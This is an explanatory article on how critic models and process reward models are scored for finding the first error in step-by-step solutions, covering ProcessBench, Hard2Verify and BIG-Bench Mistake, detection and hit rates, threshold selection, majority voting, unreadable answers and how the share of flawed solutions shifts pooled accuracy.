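# Scoring critic models on finding the first error in a solution

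## The task, the labels and the two ways a critic can be biased

A critic is a model that reads a step-by-step solution to a problem, usually one written by another language model, and reports where, if anywhere, the solution first goes wrong. It may be a prompted general language model or a process reward model, which developers train to score each step for correctness. Developers use critics because people cannot check everything that models write, and because checking only the final answer misses solutions that reach the right result by bad reasoning. Researchers test a critic on solutions in which people have already marked the first error, and compare its answers with their labels. Critics can both miss errors and report errors in sound work, so the comparison needs a scoring rule that accounts for both.

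### The task on one short solution

Suppose a notebook costs 3 dollars and a pen costs 2 dollars. Ana buys four notebooks and five pens and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model answers in four steps, numbered from 0:

- Step 0: The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
- Step 1: The pens cost 5 × 2 = 15 dollars.
- Step 2: Together they cost 12 + 15 = 27 dollars.
- Step 3: The change is 50 − 27 = 23 dollars.

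The pens cost 10 dollars, so step 1 is wrong and is the solution's first-error step. The critic should return 1. If step 1 had given 10 dollars and the later steps had followed from it, the solution would contain no error and the critic should return −1.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the task. For a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, the critic outputs one index from the set {−1, 0, …, n−1}, where −1 means that every step is correct. This use of −1 comes from programming, and the prompt in *DeepCritic* (2025) explains it to the model as the usual code for "not found". That prompt numbers the steps from 1, while ProcessBench numbers them from 0. Unless someone converts its answers, a critic that counts from 1 will be off by one whenever it finds the error, but its −1 answers will be scored correctly.

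ProcessBench's annotators counted four kinds of fault as errors: wrong calculations or formulas, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. They could also rely on their own expertise for anything outside the list.

### Why annotators stop at the first error

In steps 2 and 3 of her solution, Ana does correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Whether those steps count as correct depends on the grading rule, and published prompts give opposite rules. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard competition mathematics, instructs the critic to mark a step incorrect if it rests on earlier errors, which makes steps 1, 2 and 3 all wrong. Under the grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error, so only step 1 is wrong. The two rules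 give different labels for two of the four steps but the same first error, because nothing wrong comes before it. Zheng and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for labelling only the earliest error.

The practice is older than their benchmark. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. They then marked every earlier step correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their process reward model on labels only up to the first incorrect step, partly to limit the labelling work. They argued that when a solution has no easily checked final answer, annotators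 already have to look for its first mistake to decide whether it is correct, so recording where the mistake is adds little work.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the same label outside mathematics, to agents that call tools and search the web. Its annotators marked every step that depended on a mistake as wrong, until the agent corrected it or moved on to an unrelated subtask. The benchmark still scores separately whether a critic finds the first wrong step.

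A first-error label records the position of the earliest error, regardless of its importance. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave their annotators a physics example in which the solution misreads a height R as 2R at step 2, but a separate mistake at step 7 determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. Asking annotators which error mattered most would have required a second, less reliable judgement.

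Labelling only the first error still leaves open what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only when it affects validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a critic on labels that mark the first unjustified step, even if the step is true, so that critic should tend to flag too early by ProcessBench's standard. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of times it flagged a step before the labelled one rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This is consistent with the stricter labels making it flag earlier, though changes in the training data could also account for part of the rise. A critic can therefore lose marks for consistently applying a stricter rule. Even annotators who share a rule sometimes disagree about which step contains the first error.

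### ProcessBench

Most later work copies its scoring from ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba published in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public datasets, which cover grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Because some solutions split one thought over several paragraphs and others packed several thoughts into one, one of the models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redid the paragraph breaks in all of them. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error, and a solution stayed in the set only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same answer.

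Regardless of its final answer, a solution counts as flawed if the annotators marked at least one step wrong, and as correct if they marked none wrong.

| Subset | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Right final answers that hide a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |
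| All | 2,221 | 1,179 | 521 of 1,700 (30.6%) |

To balance the data, the team drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other subsets. The annotators then found wrong steps in many of the solutions with right answers and counted those as flawed. On Omni-MATH, this happened to more than half of the solutions with right answers, leaving about three flawed solutions for every correct one. The ratio therefore varies by subset, which matters for any score that mixes the two groups.

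A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes a solution in which a model sorts four words alphabetically. The model drops "hypochlorite" from its running order at the fourth step, then gives all four words in the correct order at the fifth.

The 51.8% describes open models of 2024 on Olympiad problems. Stronger models may do better, but they still make false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a false step in 24 of the 154 that reached the right answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of the 24. The other 22 contained errors that the model later repaired, errors in an approach it abandoned, false side remarks,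 or slips that did not change the result. A critic that passes such a solution has missed an error by the rules of the task, though often a harmless one.

Researchers still use ProcessBench regularly. *GPRM* (November 2026) lists it among its tests for locating the earliest error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follow its evaluation protocol.

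### Five outcomes and four rates

When a critic's answer meets the annotators' label, one of five things happens. Take an invented set of 100 solutions, 60 flawed and 40 correct, and a critic with these results:

| Outcome | Annotators' label | Critic's answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hit | a step | the same step | 27 |
| Wrong step named | a step | a different step | 18 |
| Missed error | a step | −1 | 15 |
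| False alarm | −1 | a step | 8 |
| Correct pass | −1 | −1 | 32 |

In the table, A_err, the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the exact step containing the first error, is 27/60 = 0.45. A_cor, the share of correct solutions that the critic passes as error-free, is 32/40 = 0.80.

A_err mixes two abilities, noticing that something is wrong and saying where. The detection rate isolates the first. It is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic flags any step, right or wrong, which is (27 + 18)/60 = 0.75. The hit rate isolates the second: among the flawed solutions that the critic flagged, it is the share in which the critic named the first-error step, or 27/45 = 0.60. The number of flagged flawed solutions cancels when one multiplies the two:

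A_err = detection rate × hit rate = (45/60) × (27/45) = 27/60 = 0.45

If the critic flags no flawed solution at all, the hit rate has no value and A_err is zero.

The detection rate and the hit rate are worth reporting separately because they can differ widely. Yeadon and colleagues ran eight critics on their physics solutions without showing them the reference answers. On average, the critics detected 61.9% of flawed solutions but named the exact step in only 26.1%, which implies a hit rate of about 0.42. More than half of the flags on flawed solutions pointed to the wrong step, more often after the true first error than before it. The detection rate alone would overstate how often these critics found the first error by more than a factor of two.

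To score on a correct solution, the critic only has to return −1, but on a flawed solution it has to both recognize that there is an error and locate the first one. A_cor therefore tends to be higher than A_err even for a critic with no bias, so a gap between them is weak evidence of bias by itself.

Papers name these rates inconsistently. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, treat a sound solution as the positive case, so their "true positive rate" is A_cor and their "true negative rate" is A_err. Yeadon and colleagues treat an error as the positive case and call the detection rate "sensitivity". Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of models that audit other models' recommendations, call the detection rate the "hit rate" and use "sensitivity" for a different quantity.

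### Over-flagging and under-flagging critics

An over-flagging critic tends to report an error whether or not the solution contains one, so it misses few errors but raises false alarms on many correct solutions. An under-flagging critic passes nearly all correct solutions, but also most flawed ones. Among the eight physics critics, deepseek-v4flash detected 97.2% of flawed solutions and passed only 7.8% of correct ones, while kimi-k3, which ran with little reasoning to save money, detected 38.9% and passed 89.9%. ProcessBench has more extreme cases, such as a small Llama model that passed 6.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions and a small Qwen coding model that passed all of them but located 7.7% of the errors.

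Zhou and colleagues studied how the mistakes arise in one model, Qwen3-8B. When it missed an error, its written check tended to repeat the faulty step without recalculating it. When it raised a false alarm, it tended to treat a minor wording problem as a reasoning error. They shifted the model's internal activations to make it stricter, which cut missed errors by up to a third on the MATH subset. A shift that made it more lenient cut false alarms by up to 56.5%. Each shift raised one accuracy and lowered the other when applied to every solution.

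This kind of bias is distinct from skill. Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two cases apart from how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. Chen and colleagues changed how much evidence models needed without making them worse at telling the cases apart. They had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, and attached increasingly long accounts of how carefully the recommender had checked its work. The models still caught at least 99% of the planted errors, but the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

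*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of models that judge whether answers are right, concludes that they lean toward accepting, though it also cites a reward model that leaned the other way, accepting 2.0% of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. These models judge whole responses and do not locate the step containing the error, so the finding is only weak evidence about critics.

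On the invented set of 100 solutions, two biased critics might compare with the first one as follows.

| | First critic | Over-flagging critic | Under-flagging critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hits | 27 | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong step named | 18 | 27 | 3 |
| Missed errors | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| False alarms | 8 | 36 | 2 |
| Correct passes | 32 | 4 | 38 |
| Detection rate | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
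| A_err | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A_cor | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The over-flagging critic scores highest on detection rate and A_err. Extra flags on flawed solutions can only raise these rates, since flagging the wrong step scores no worse than flagging nothing, and neither rate counts the critic's 36 false alarms. The under-flagging critic scores highest on A_cor, because flagging less can only help on correct solutions and A_cor does not count missed errors. It also has the highest hit rate, because it flags only the errors that are easiest to see and the 45 it missed do not enter the calculation. Each of the four rates, used alone, therefore ranks a biased critic above the first critic, although the first critic answers 59 of the 100 solutions exactly right, against 34 for the over-flagging critic and 50 for the under-flagging one.

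## Turning a critic's output into one predicted step

The critics in the invented example each returned a step number or −1. Real critics return a written critique, a list of verdicts or a row of scores, and sometimes text that breaks off before a verdict. Whoever runs the evaluation has to turn this output into one prediction, and the method they use can change A_err and A_cor as much as switching models would. It also affects ProcessBench's headline score, the harmonic mean 2 × A_err × A_cor / (A_err + A_cor), which is high only when both accuracies are high.

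### Asking for the index or for a verdict on every step

Zheng and colleagues prompt the critic directly for the index of the first wrong step. The alternative is to ask for a verdict on every step and predict the first step judged wrong, or −1 if there is none. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) uses the second method on ProcessBench and also runs a critic that names the index in a single pass.

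A verdict on every step gives the critic many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly rejects each sound step with probability q, independently of the other steps. It passes a correct solution of n steps only if it accepts all of them, so

A_cor = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.03 and n = 10, A_cor is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, so a critic that judges 97% of sound steps correctly would raise a false alarm on more than a quarter of correct ten-step solutions. To pass 95% of them, it would need a q of about 0.005. A_cor also falls as solutions get longer. ProcessBench's correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, and at q = 0.03 these lengths give an A_cor of about 0.86 and 0.77. The critic would therefore have a lower A_cor on OlympiadBench even if it judged single steps equally well on both subsets.

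False alarms also lower A_err. If k sound steps come before the first error, and the critic recognizes the wrong step with probability d, it identifies the exact step with probability (1 − q)ᵏ × d. For k = 4 and d = 0.6 this is 0.53 rather than 0.6, because the critic sometimes stops at a sound step before it reaches the error.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms on different steps are independent. With the same 3% rate over ten steps, A_cor could be as low as 0.70 if no two false alarms fell in the same solution, or as high as 0.97 if they all fell in the same few solutions. On *Hard2Verify*, the process reward model UniversalPRM-7B accepted 80.00% of correct steps but passed only 27.78% of correct solutions. The benchmark's solutions average 9.3 steps, for which independence would predict about 13%, so this model's false alarms compound, but less than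 the formula implies.

Hard2Verify's rule that a step is also wrong if it relies on an earlier error is a specific reason to expect prompted critics' false verdicts to cluster. A critic that wrongly rejects step 2 may then reject steps 3 to 9 as well, giving eight false verdicts but getting only one solution wrong.

Asking for the index directly does not remove the risk, because the critic must still accept every step before it can answer −1. Zhou and colleagues, who ask for the index, describe a false alarm as rejecting a particular correct step. The comparison between the two prompts therefore depends on whether q stays the same, and Hard2Verify's results suggest that it does not. Hard2Verify ran 23 prompted critics both ways. The table gives three of them, with per-step accuracies calculated from the published averages and harmonic means.

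| Critic | Prompt | A_err (%) | A_cor (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Index | 62.66 | 78.57 | 69.72 |
| GPT-5 | Every step | 67.72 | 85.71 | 75.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Index | 52.53 | 52.38 | 52.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Every step | 51.27 | 80.95 | 62.78 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Index | 30.38 | 88.10 | 45.18 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Every step | 20.25 | 97.62 | 33.55 |

Per-step verdicts raised A_cor for 19 of the 23 critics and lowered it for three. Most critics therefore gave fewer false alarms when they had to judge every step, whereas the formula predicts more for a fixed q. The harmonic mean rose for 12 critics and fell for 11.

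Per-step verdicts improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by removing many of its false alarms. It flagged 20 of the 42 correct solutions when asked for the index and only 8 when asked for every verdict, while its exact hits barely changed, from 83 to 81 of 158 flawed solutions. Seed-OSS-36B already accepted most correct solutions when asked for the index, so it had less to gain. Per-step verdicts made it even more lenient, and it lost 16 of its 48 exact hits.

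Hard2Verify suggests that judging every step forces closer inspection, which helps models strong enough to do it well. GPT-5 fits this account, since both of its accuracies rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits less well, because it found no more errors than before. The wording of the prompts may also matter. The index prompt tells the critic to identify the first incorrect step and only later says there may be none, whereas the per-step prompt asks neutrally whether each step is correct. The experiment changed the wording and the answer format together, so it cannot separate their effects. Hard2Verify recommends choosing the prompt for each critic individually. That choice, like the choice of a threshold, should be made on solutions outside the test set.

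### Choosing a threshold for a process reward model

To turn a process reward model's step scores into a prediction, the evaluator picks a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it. Suppose such a model gives the four steps of Ana's solution, in which step 1 is the first error, scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.60:

| Threshold | First step below it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none (−1) | missed error |
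| 0.35 | step 2 | wrong step, too late |
| 0.50 | step 1 | exact hit |
| 0.95 | step 0 | wrong step, too early |

Raising the threshold can only add flags, so A_cor can only fall or stay the same. A_err can rise or fall, because a higher threshold catches errors that a lower one missed but can also replace an exact hit with a flag on an earlier, sound step. *FreePRM* (2025), which trains a process reward model without step labels, tested a range of thresholds on ProcessBench. As the threshold rose, A_cor fell gradually, while A_err and the harmonic mean rose at first and then dropped sharply. The harmonic mean peaked at a threshold of 0.9, well above the 0.5 that someone might pick by default.

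Zheng and colleagues needed a threshold for two models from the developer Skywork. They chose the value with the highest harmonic mean on the GSM8K subset and used it on all four subsets. In an appendix they also fitted a separate threshold to each subset. The results for Skywork-PRM-7B on OlympiadBench were:

| Threshold chosen on | A_err (%) | A_cor (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
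| OlympiadBench itself | 18.9 | 48.1 | 27.1 |

The second row flatters the model, because the same solutions both chose the threshold and produced the score. On any finite test set, some thresholds do better than they would on new solutions and others do worse, purely by chance. Picking the winner favours the lucky ones. If F̂(τ) is the score at threshold τ on a randomly drawn test set, and E is the average over many such draws, then

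E[max F̂(τ)] ≥ max E[F̂(τ)]

The left side is the average score when the best threshold is picked after seeing each test set. The right side is the average score when the best threshold is fixed beforehand. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the fitted results an upper bound.

Probably only part of the 4.2-point gap comes from fitting the threshold to the same solutions used for scoring. With the fitted threshold, the model passed about 55 more of the 339 correct solutions without losing exact hits, which is probably too many to be due to luck. The threshold chosen on GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic was probably too strict for Olympiad problems, so it made the model look more prone to over-flagging than it needed to be. Choosing a threshold on some of the OlympiadBench solutions and scoring the model on the rest would separate the two effects. The GSM8K score of 70.8 has the same flaw as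 the fitted OlympiadBench score, because the threshold was chosen on GSM8K, and it counts toward the model's published average of 42.1.

Later work has kept the general method but varied the details. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also uses GSM8K, but to choose both the threshold and the method of judging a step. One candidate method accepts a step if the model's reward rises by enough between the end of the previous step and the end of this one. Searching over methods and thresholds together makes it more likely that the selected combination did well on GSM8K by chance. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead chooses thresholds on the MATH subset for three of the models it compares, and uses the other three models' correctness predictions directly. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same process reward model without an error in either.

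*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adjusts the scores before applying a threshold. Its model estimates both the probability μ that a step is correct and a concentration κ, which is higher when that estimate is more certain. The adjusted score is μ − 0.5σ, where σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). A step with μ = 0.8 scores 0.70 if κ = 3 and 0.75 if κ = 15, so a threshold of 0.72 flags the step only in the first case. The adjustment mainly changes which steps the model flags first. It never raises a score, so it could flag more steps at a fixed threshold, but the evaluation then picks a new threshold to maximize validation F1, which can offset a general drop in scores.

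Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, chose the threshold for flagging a step without using the test solutions. They trained small classifiers to judge each step from a language model's internal signals, and tested them on ProcessBench solutions from seven generators. For each generator and subset, they divided the solutions into five parts, keeping all solutions to the same problem together. They trained the classifier on three parts, used a fourth to select settings for the neural networks, and tested on the fifth. After trying up to 50 thresholds on the training parts, they applied the best one to the test part, and rotated the parts until each had served as the test. If two thresholds tied, they took the lower one, which flags fewer steps.

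Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can overfit, because it is chosen on the same solutions the classifier was trained on. A classifier often separates right from wrong steps more cleanly on its training data than on new data, so the chosen threshold may work poorly on new solutions. This can lower the test score, but it doesn't inflate it, as choosing the threshold on the test part would. Reserving separate solutions for choosing the threshold would avoid the problem, but this is hard with small datasets. One of their groups had 41 solutions, of which only four were correct, too few to put one in each of the five parts.

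### One answer or a vote over several

A prompted critic can give different answers to the same solution if the evaluator samples it repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues sampled each open model eight times and took a majority vote. They also report results for greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so produces a single answer. On OlympiadBench the choice made a large difference to some critics:

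| Critic | Decoding | A_err (%) | A_cor (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Greedy | 37.8 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Vote over eight | 61.4 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B | Greedy | 20.9 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B | Vote over eight | 12.0 | 92.0 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greedy | 19.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vote over eight | 32.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

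Voting raised the harmonic mean for 14 of the 17 open models on this subset. It favors the critic's most common answer, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. If a critic answers −1 on a correct solution with probability 0.7 each time, at least five of eight samples will be −1 about 81% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, that falls to about 6%. Voting can therefore strengthen a bias, as it seems to have done for both Llama models. Meta-Llama-3-70B moved toward passing everything, and Llama-3.1-8B, which already flagged nearly every correct solution, passed even fewer.

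Voting over step numbers is also biased toward −1, because samples that find no error all give the same answer, while samples that find one may place it at different steps. Suppose three samples answer −1, two give step 4, two give step 5 and one gives step 6. Five of the eight report an error, but −1 has the most votes. An evaluator could avoid this by taking one vote on whether there is an error and, if there is, a second on its position.

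Voting on each step separately gives a different result. Suppose the five samples that report an error also reject every later step, as Hard2Verify's prompt instructs when those steps depend on the error. Then two samples reject step 4, four reject step 5 and five reject step 6. The vote now detects the error, but step 5 is tied, so the prediction is step 5 or step 6 depending on how the evaluator breaks the tie.

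With eight samples, ties are possible under either method. ProcessBench's paper does not specify a rule for breaking them, and *Hard2Verify*, which votes on step verdicts, breaks them arbitrarily. The rule matters most when −1 ties with a step, because choosing −1 favours A_cor and choosing the step favours A_err. An evaluator who takes the smallest number, intending to pick the earliest step, will pick −1 every time such a tie occurs. Ties can also occur with an odd number of samples, since nine votes can split four, four and one.

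QwQ-32B-Preview improved on both accuracies, so a shift toward stricter or more lenient answers cannot explain its gain. The comparison replaced a greedy answer with a vote over sampled ones, so some of the gain may come from voting and some from sampling. Greedy decoding may have suited this model badly, and scoring a single sampled answer would have shown how much. Hard2Verify drew 32 answers per solution from gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting and simulated votes over 4 to 16 of them, but the harmonic mean over individual steps hardly changed. Switching the model to its high reasoning setting raised that score from 59.69 to 70.93. The voting test scored every step, so it does not rule out a gain in locating the first error.

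The decoding method can also reverse a ranking. In ProcessBench's main table, QwQ-32B-Preview averages 71.5 with a vote over eight answers, and GPT-4o averages 61.9 with one greedy answer. When QwQ-32B-Preview also uses greedy decoding, its average is 49.1, well below GPT-4o's.

### Answers without a readable verdict

Some answers contain no prediction that a program can extract. The critic may reach its output limit before it finishes reasoning, leave out the box that should hold the index, or give nine verdicts for a ten-step solution. The evaluator can count such an answer as wrong, read it as −1, or exclude the solution from the calculation.

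The under-flagging critic from the invented set named the exact step in 12 of 60 flawed solutions and passed 38 of 40 correct ones. Suppose that 20 of its −1 answers, 12 on flawed solutions and 8 on correct ones, came from outputs that broke off before the verdict.

| Treatment of unreadable answers | A_err | A_cor | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 12/60 = 0.20 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 0.32 |
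| Read as −1 | 12/60 = 0.20 | 38/40 = 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Drop | 12/48 = 0.25 | 30/32 = 0.94 | 0.39 |

Dropping unfinished answers gives this critic its highest score, because it removes 12 flawed solutions on which the critic found nothing. Critics may well fail to finish most often on the hardest solutions, in which case dropping these answers makes the test easier for the critics that fail to finish. Two critics are also no longer scored on the same set of solutions.

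Treating failures as −1 hides them, since a critic that never produced a verdict would get an A_cor of 1. It can also raise the score of an over-flagging critic. The one in the invented set had an A_err of 0.50, an A_cor of 0.10 and a harmonic mean of 0.17. If a fifth of its answers became unreadable, including 6 exact hits and 8 false alarms, treating those answers as −1 would lower its A_err to 0.40 but raise its A_cor to 0.30, doubling its harmonic mean to 0.34.

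Counting failures as wrong avoids both problems, but it can make a critic with poor formatting look like a poor judge of mathematics. In the table it lowers the under-flagging critic's A_cor to 0.75, which a reader could mistake for a higher rate of false alarms. The number of unreadable answers should therefore be reported beside the score. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems that change state, counts unreadable answers as incorrect, keeps them in the denominator, and releases a record of which answers failed. If an answer lacks the required marker, its program looks for the last standalone integer before treating the answer as unreadable. That fallback would be risky for critics, whose explanations are full of numbers. For example, a critique of Ana's solution that ends by giving the correct change as 28 dollars would yield a prediction of step 28.

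ProcessBench does not state how it treats unreadable answers. Neither does the benchmark's documentation in EvalScope, a toolkit for running evaluations, which asks for the index in a box and reports the two accuracies and their harmonic mean. The published results suggest that unreadable answers count as wrong under greedy decoding and are ignored in votes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, passed every correct GSM8K solution when eight samples were put to a vote, but with greedy decoding it passed only 20.2% of them and located none of the 207 errors. If false alarms caused the low greedy A_cor, the model would have had to flag about four in five correct solutions without once naming the right step in a flawed one, and then flag no correct solutions in the vote. More likely, most of its greedy answers were unreadable. Part of the gain from voting would then come from having eight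 chances to produce a readable answer, which could also have helped QwQ-32B-Preview.

Process reward models can also lack output for some steps. Kim and colleagues cut solutions off after 2,048 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. They treated any step entirely beyond the cut as unflagged and kept its solution in the calculation, so their classifiers could not find a first error there. This rule affected only eight steps in four of their 1,994 solutions. With longer solutions or a tighter limit, it would make every classifier look more prone to under-flagging.

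## Exact-step accuracy and what one pooled figure hides

Once each output has been reduced to a single prediction, the simplest score counts exact matches with the labels. The critic must name the first-error step if the solution is flawed and return −1 if it is correct. If the label is step 5, answers of 4, 1 and −1 all score zero. Pooled accuracy is the share of exact matches across all solutions, flawed and correct together.

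### The mix of solutions decides which bias pays

If e is the share of flawed solutions in the test set, then

pooled accuracy = e × A_err + (1 − e) × A_cor

The invented set of 100 solutions has e = 0.60, so the first critic's pooled accuracy is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.59. In the table, each invented critic's two accuracies stay fixed and only e changes.

| Share of flawed solutions (e) | First critic | Over-flagging critic | Under-flagging critic |
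|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Each critic ranks first in one row. The under-flagging critic leads when e is below 0.375, and the over-flagging critic leads when e is above about 0.93.

The formula also shows when a gain in one accuracy outweighs a loss in the other. Suppose a stricter prompt raises A_err by x points and lowers A_cor by y points. Pooled accuracy rises if e × x is greater than (1 − e) × y. With three flawed solutions for every correct one, pooled accuracy rises as long as A_cor falls by less than three points for each point A_err gains. With three correct solutions for every flawed one, it rises only if A_err gains more than three points for each point A_cor loses.

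Benchmark builders set e, the share of solutions that are flawed, often as a by-product of some other decision. ProcessBench balanced right and wrong final answers and got 65% flawed solutions. Hard2Verify has 79%. Yeadon and colleagues took one solution per physics question from each of three models, without balancing right and wrong answers, and got 45%. Their eight critics named the exact step in 26.1% of flawed solutions on average and accepted 65.5% of correct ones. Their pooled accuracy was therefore about 48%, but the same two rates would give 34% on Hard2Verify's mix.

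Such recalculations assume that A_err and A_cor stay the same when the mix changes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) uses the term prevalence scaling for inflating or deflating one class while keeping the proportions of the different errors within it. The assumption is reasonable if a builder draws more solutions of the same kind. It is weaker between two benchmarks, because the one with more flawed solutions may also have errors that are harder to find.

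### BIG-Bench Mistake

BIG-Bench Mistake, an early benchmark for this task, had this problem because it reported pooled accuracy. Tyen and colleagues released it in November 2023. It contains 2,186 reasoning traces by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google language model, on five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and Dyck languages (closing a sequence of brackets in the right order).

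By their labels, 1,708 of the traces, or 78%, contain a mistake. The team wanted its annotators to find many mistakes in the time they spent, so for each of the four tasks that people labelled, it drew 255 traces with wrong final answers and only 45 with right ones. A program labelled most of the bracket traces. The share of traces with mistakes varies by task, and is 79% in arithmetic but 98% in logical deduction, where only six of the 300 traces have no mistakes.

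Tyen and colleagues prompted critics in three ways, each time with three worked examples:

- The critic reads the whole trace and gives the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there is none.
- The critic reads the trace up to one step and answers yes or no on whether that step is correct. A new call then covers the next step, without the earlier verdicts. The first "No" becomes the prediction.
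- The critic does the same, but reasons in writing before each verdict.

The overall figures below are GPT-4's published scores, each an unweighted mean of its accuracies on the five tasks. The other two columns are unweighted means of the published task results, calculated separately for traces with and without mistakes.

| Prompting method | Overall (%) | Flawed traces (%) | Mistake-free traces (%) |
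|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 39.80 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| Each step, verdict only | 52.87 | 50.3 | 78.0 |
| Each step, reasoning first | 43.40 | 44.4 | 36.0 |

Both step-by-step methods beat the whole-trace prompt overall, but Tyen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this result. Accuracy on mistake-free traces falls considerably from the first method to the third, and per-step prompting looks better overall because the dataset has so few of them.

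The warning matters most for the third method. If half the traces had been mistake-free, the averages in the table would give about 60% for the whole-trace prompt, 64% for plain step verdicts and 40% for verdicts with reasoning. Plain step verdicts would still lead, but reasoning before each verdict would drop from second place to last. It beats the whole-trace prompt only when more than about 84% of traces contain a mistake. With the third method, GPT-4 got all six mistake-free logical deduction traces wrong, and those six carry a fifth of the weight in the last column. Without that task the fall is smaller but still large, from 80.6% to 45.0%.

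Tyen and colleagues suspect that false alarms compounded over the extra calls. As described earlier, Hard2Verify found the opposite for most critics. The two results need not conflict, since Hard2Verify used different prompts and critics that were two years newer, but they do show that step verdicts do not always cause more false alarms.

A pooled score can be low almost entirely because the test set has few mistake-free traces, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's result on the word-sorting task shows. Given whole traces, it accepted all 34 mistake-free ones and located none of the 266 mistakes, so its published accuracy was 34/300, or 11.33%. The same behaviour would have scored 50% on a set where half the traces were mistake-free.

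### Reasoning models on the same traces

GPT-4's results are now of historical interest. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested a range of reasoning models on BIG-Bench Mistake, with no worked examples in the prompt. These models write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table shows results for three of them beside GPT-4's whole-trace results from 2023.

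| Task | GPT-4 (%) | QwQ-32B (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 17.1 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The plain mean for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, is 83.7%, more than twice GPT-4's. A year earlier, the bracket task had still seemed hard enough for Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) to include it in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a benchmark designed to be difficult for the models of the time.

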